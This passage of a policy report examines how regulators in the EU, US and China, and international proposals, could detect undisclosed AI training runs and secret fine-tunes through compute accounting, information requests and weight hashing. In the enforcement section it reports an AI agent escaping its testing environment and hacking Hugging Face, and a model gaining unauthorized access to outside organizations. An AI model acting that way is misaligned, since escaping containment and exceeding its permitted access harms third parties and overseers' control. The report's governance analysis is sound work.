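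The guidelines treat fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. When a developer trains its own model further, before or after release, the Commission considers the result the same model. The extra FLOP count toward the total, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date. But the guidelines don't describe a second notification for a model that has already crossed the threshold. The secret fine-tune of the chatbot in the opening example would add about one part in 160,000 to the total. It would take more than 4,000 such fine-tunes to raise the second digit of the reported figure by one.

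When a different company modifies the model, it takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 10 million chip-hours. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure can instead use a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. The one-third rule does not exempt a developer that secretly retrains its own model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

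The EU AI Office has two main ways to investigate. It can request information, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the foundation of enforcement because companies face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through a programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

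The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would track the Commission's activity. Shavit recommends similar secrecy for tests of training transcripts.

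The AI Office's powers go further than requesting documents, and an evaluator could use them to hash the weights on the machines that answer customers. But the EU AI Act has no provision for entering a company's premises, inspecting chips in person or installing sensors, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The AI Office's power also applies to a particular model, so using it would not rule out other training on the company's chips.

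The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This could exclude a model produced by an undisclosed run if the company kept it to itself. The guidelines narrow this gap somewhat by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it sells. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

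### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, briefly required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with their security measures and safety test results. It also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, the information an inspector needs first for compute accounting.

The order's reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections, or 100,000 H100s at the speed used in the example ledger. A company would not have had to report a site with 3,819 chips, enough for the run in Shavit's example. The order relied on company reports and gave officials no right to visit sites. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never completed the rule, and President Trump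 revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Under export law, Commerce Department officers can visit foreign buyers to confirm that exported chips are where they should be. In China, they need the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry. The visits help count chips but do not show what the chips have computed.

California now has the more detailed law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

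The law counts fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, but it does not require companies to report the total. A transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their risk assessments. These companies must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law does not let the state inspect data centers.

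Under SB 53, a company has to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it writes its own criteria for what counts as substantial. A light fine-tune that changes a chatbot's answers about one election would probably not meet them. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, which does not cover the harm from a slanted chatbot.

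The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, any changes needed to definitions such as "frontier model". The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that the law covers a given model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, resembles California's SB 53. The two laws cover the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

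The main difference is that New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The amended act gives the department broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to ask for more information about computing, but that is untested. The office announced its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

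Several federal bills would go further:

- The Chip Security Act, with its location checks, would help establish where exported chips are but not what they do.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Enforcing a pause would require some way to find runs that ignored it.
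- A third bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Casar has said that a priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

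### China

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulators can inspect services offered to the public and ask providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Providers must also give regulators the necessary technical support. The measures set no compute threshold and exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

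In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. The draft concerns technology leaving the country, so no one could use it to find out how much training takes place inside China. In November China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could eventually cover training, but foreign governments would still have to rely on what China chose to share.

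### What outsiders have obtained

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened a whistleblower channel, which might be its best chance of learning about a small secret fine-tune.

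*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first contested case, relying on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

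The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said the Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention training compute. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act's research exemption puts models still in testing outside the Office's authority. If they are right, the exemption would also cover much undisclosed training.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded information from AI companies under its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according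 to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

The FTC's power to investigate deception fits the opening example better than most AI laws do. A company that tells customers its chatbot's principles will not change, and then secretly changes them, may have deceived those customers whatever the size of the fine-tune. The FTC could demand the company's job records and question its engineers under oath. If nobody logged the fine-tune, however, there would be no weight snapshot from the chip to subpoena, and the agency would depend on the engineers' honesty.

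The most detailed published look inside an AI company came from an agreement in which Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

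So an outsider with internal data can correct a company's account of itself, as an auditor of the voluntary compute disclosures described earlier would have to do. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR also depended on Anthropic's consent, and it was measuring the pace of research, which doesn't require a full count of chip-hours.

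### Between governments

No international agreement yet gives a government the right to inspect another country's AI chips. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. The incident channel could let one government ask the other about a suspicious training run, but the other would not have to prove its answer.

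Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

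Inspection rights appear in proposals that governments have not adopted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

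Coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use in approved facilities. They would find the chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", which one government can demand when it suspects another of a violation. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and interview researchers to check compliance.

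These powers would support most of the methods researchers have proposed for large runs, but the agreement would still allow small runs. A run just below 10²² FLOP takes 116 H100s one day at full speed, and the secret fine-tune in the opening example is about one-fortieth that size. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest reaching it in stages.

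### What the law would have to add

Chip records would require a directory of chips and their owners, firmware that takes the snapshots, and a right to examine chips chosen at random. Neither EU nor US law provides any of these. A company could voluntarily agree to all three, much as Anthropic voluntarily gave data to METR, but one hiding a training run could refuse.

Compute accounting would need a register of clusters. The 2023 order started one, but later orders dropped it. The order's threshold for registering a cluster was also too high, since just over 300 H100s running at full speed could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a year. The AI Office or the FTC could ask a company for its job records, but neither has a routine way to compare those records with readings from the chips.

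Enforcing either system would take more staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Shavit's worldwide sampling scheme would need about 240 inspectors for the chips that existed in mid-2026.

The check that would expose the slanted chatbot needs a much smaller change in the law. Harm to an election plausibly counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, whose definition includes harm to "society as a whole". The AI Office could therefore ask for access to the hosting systems and hash the weights serving customers. It would also need a hash of the approved weights for comparison, which the Act does not explicitly require developers to deposit. Depositing one at each release would take a developer almost no effort.
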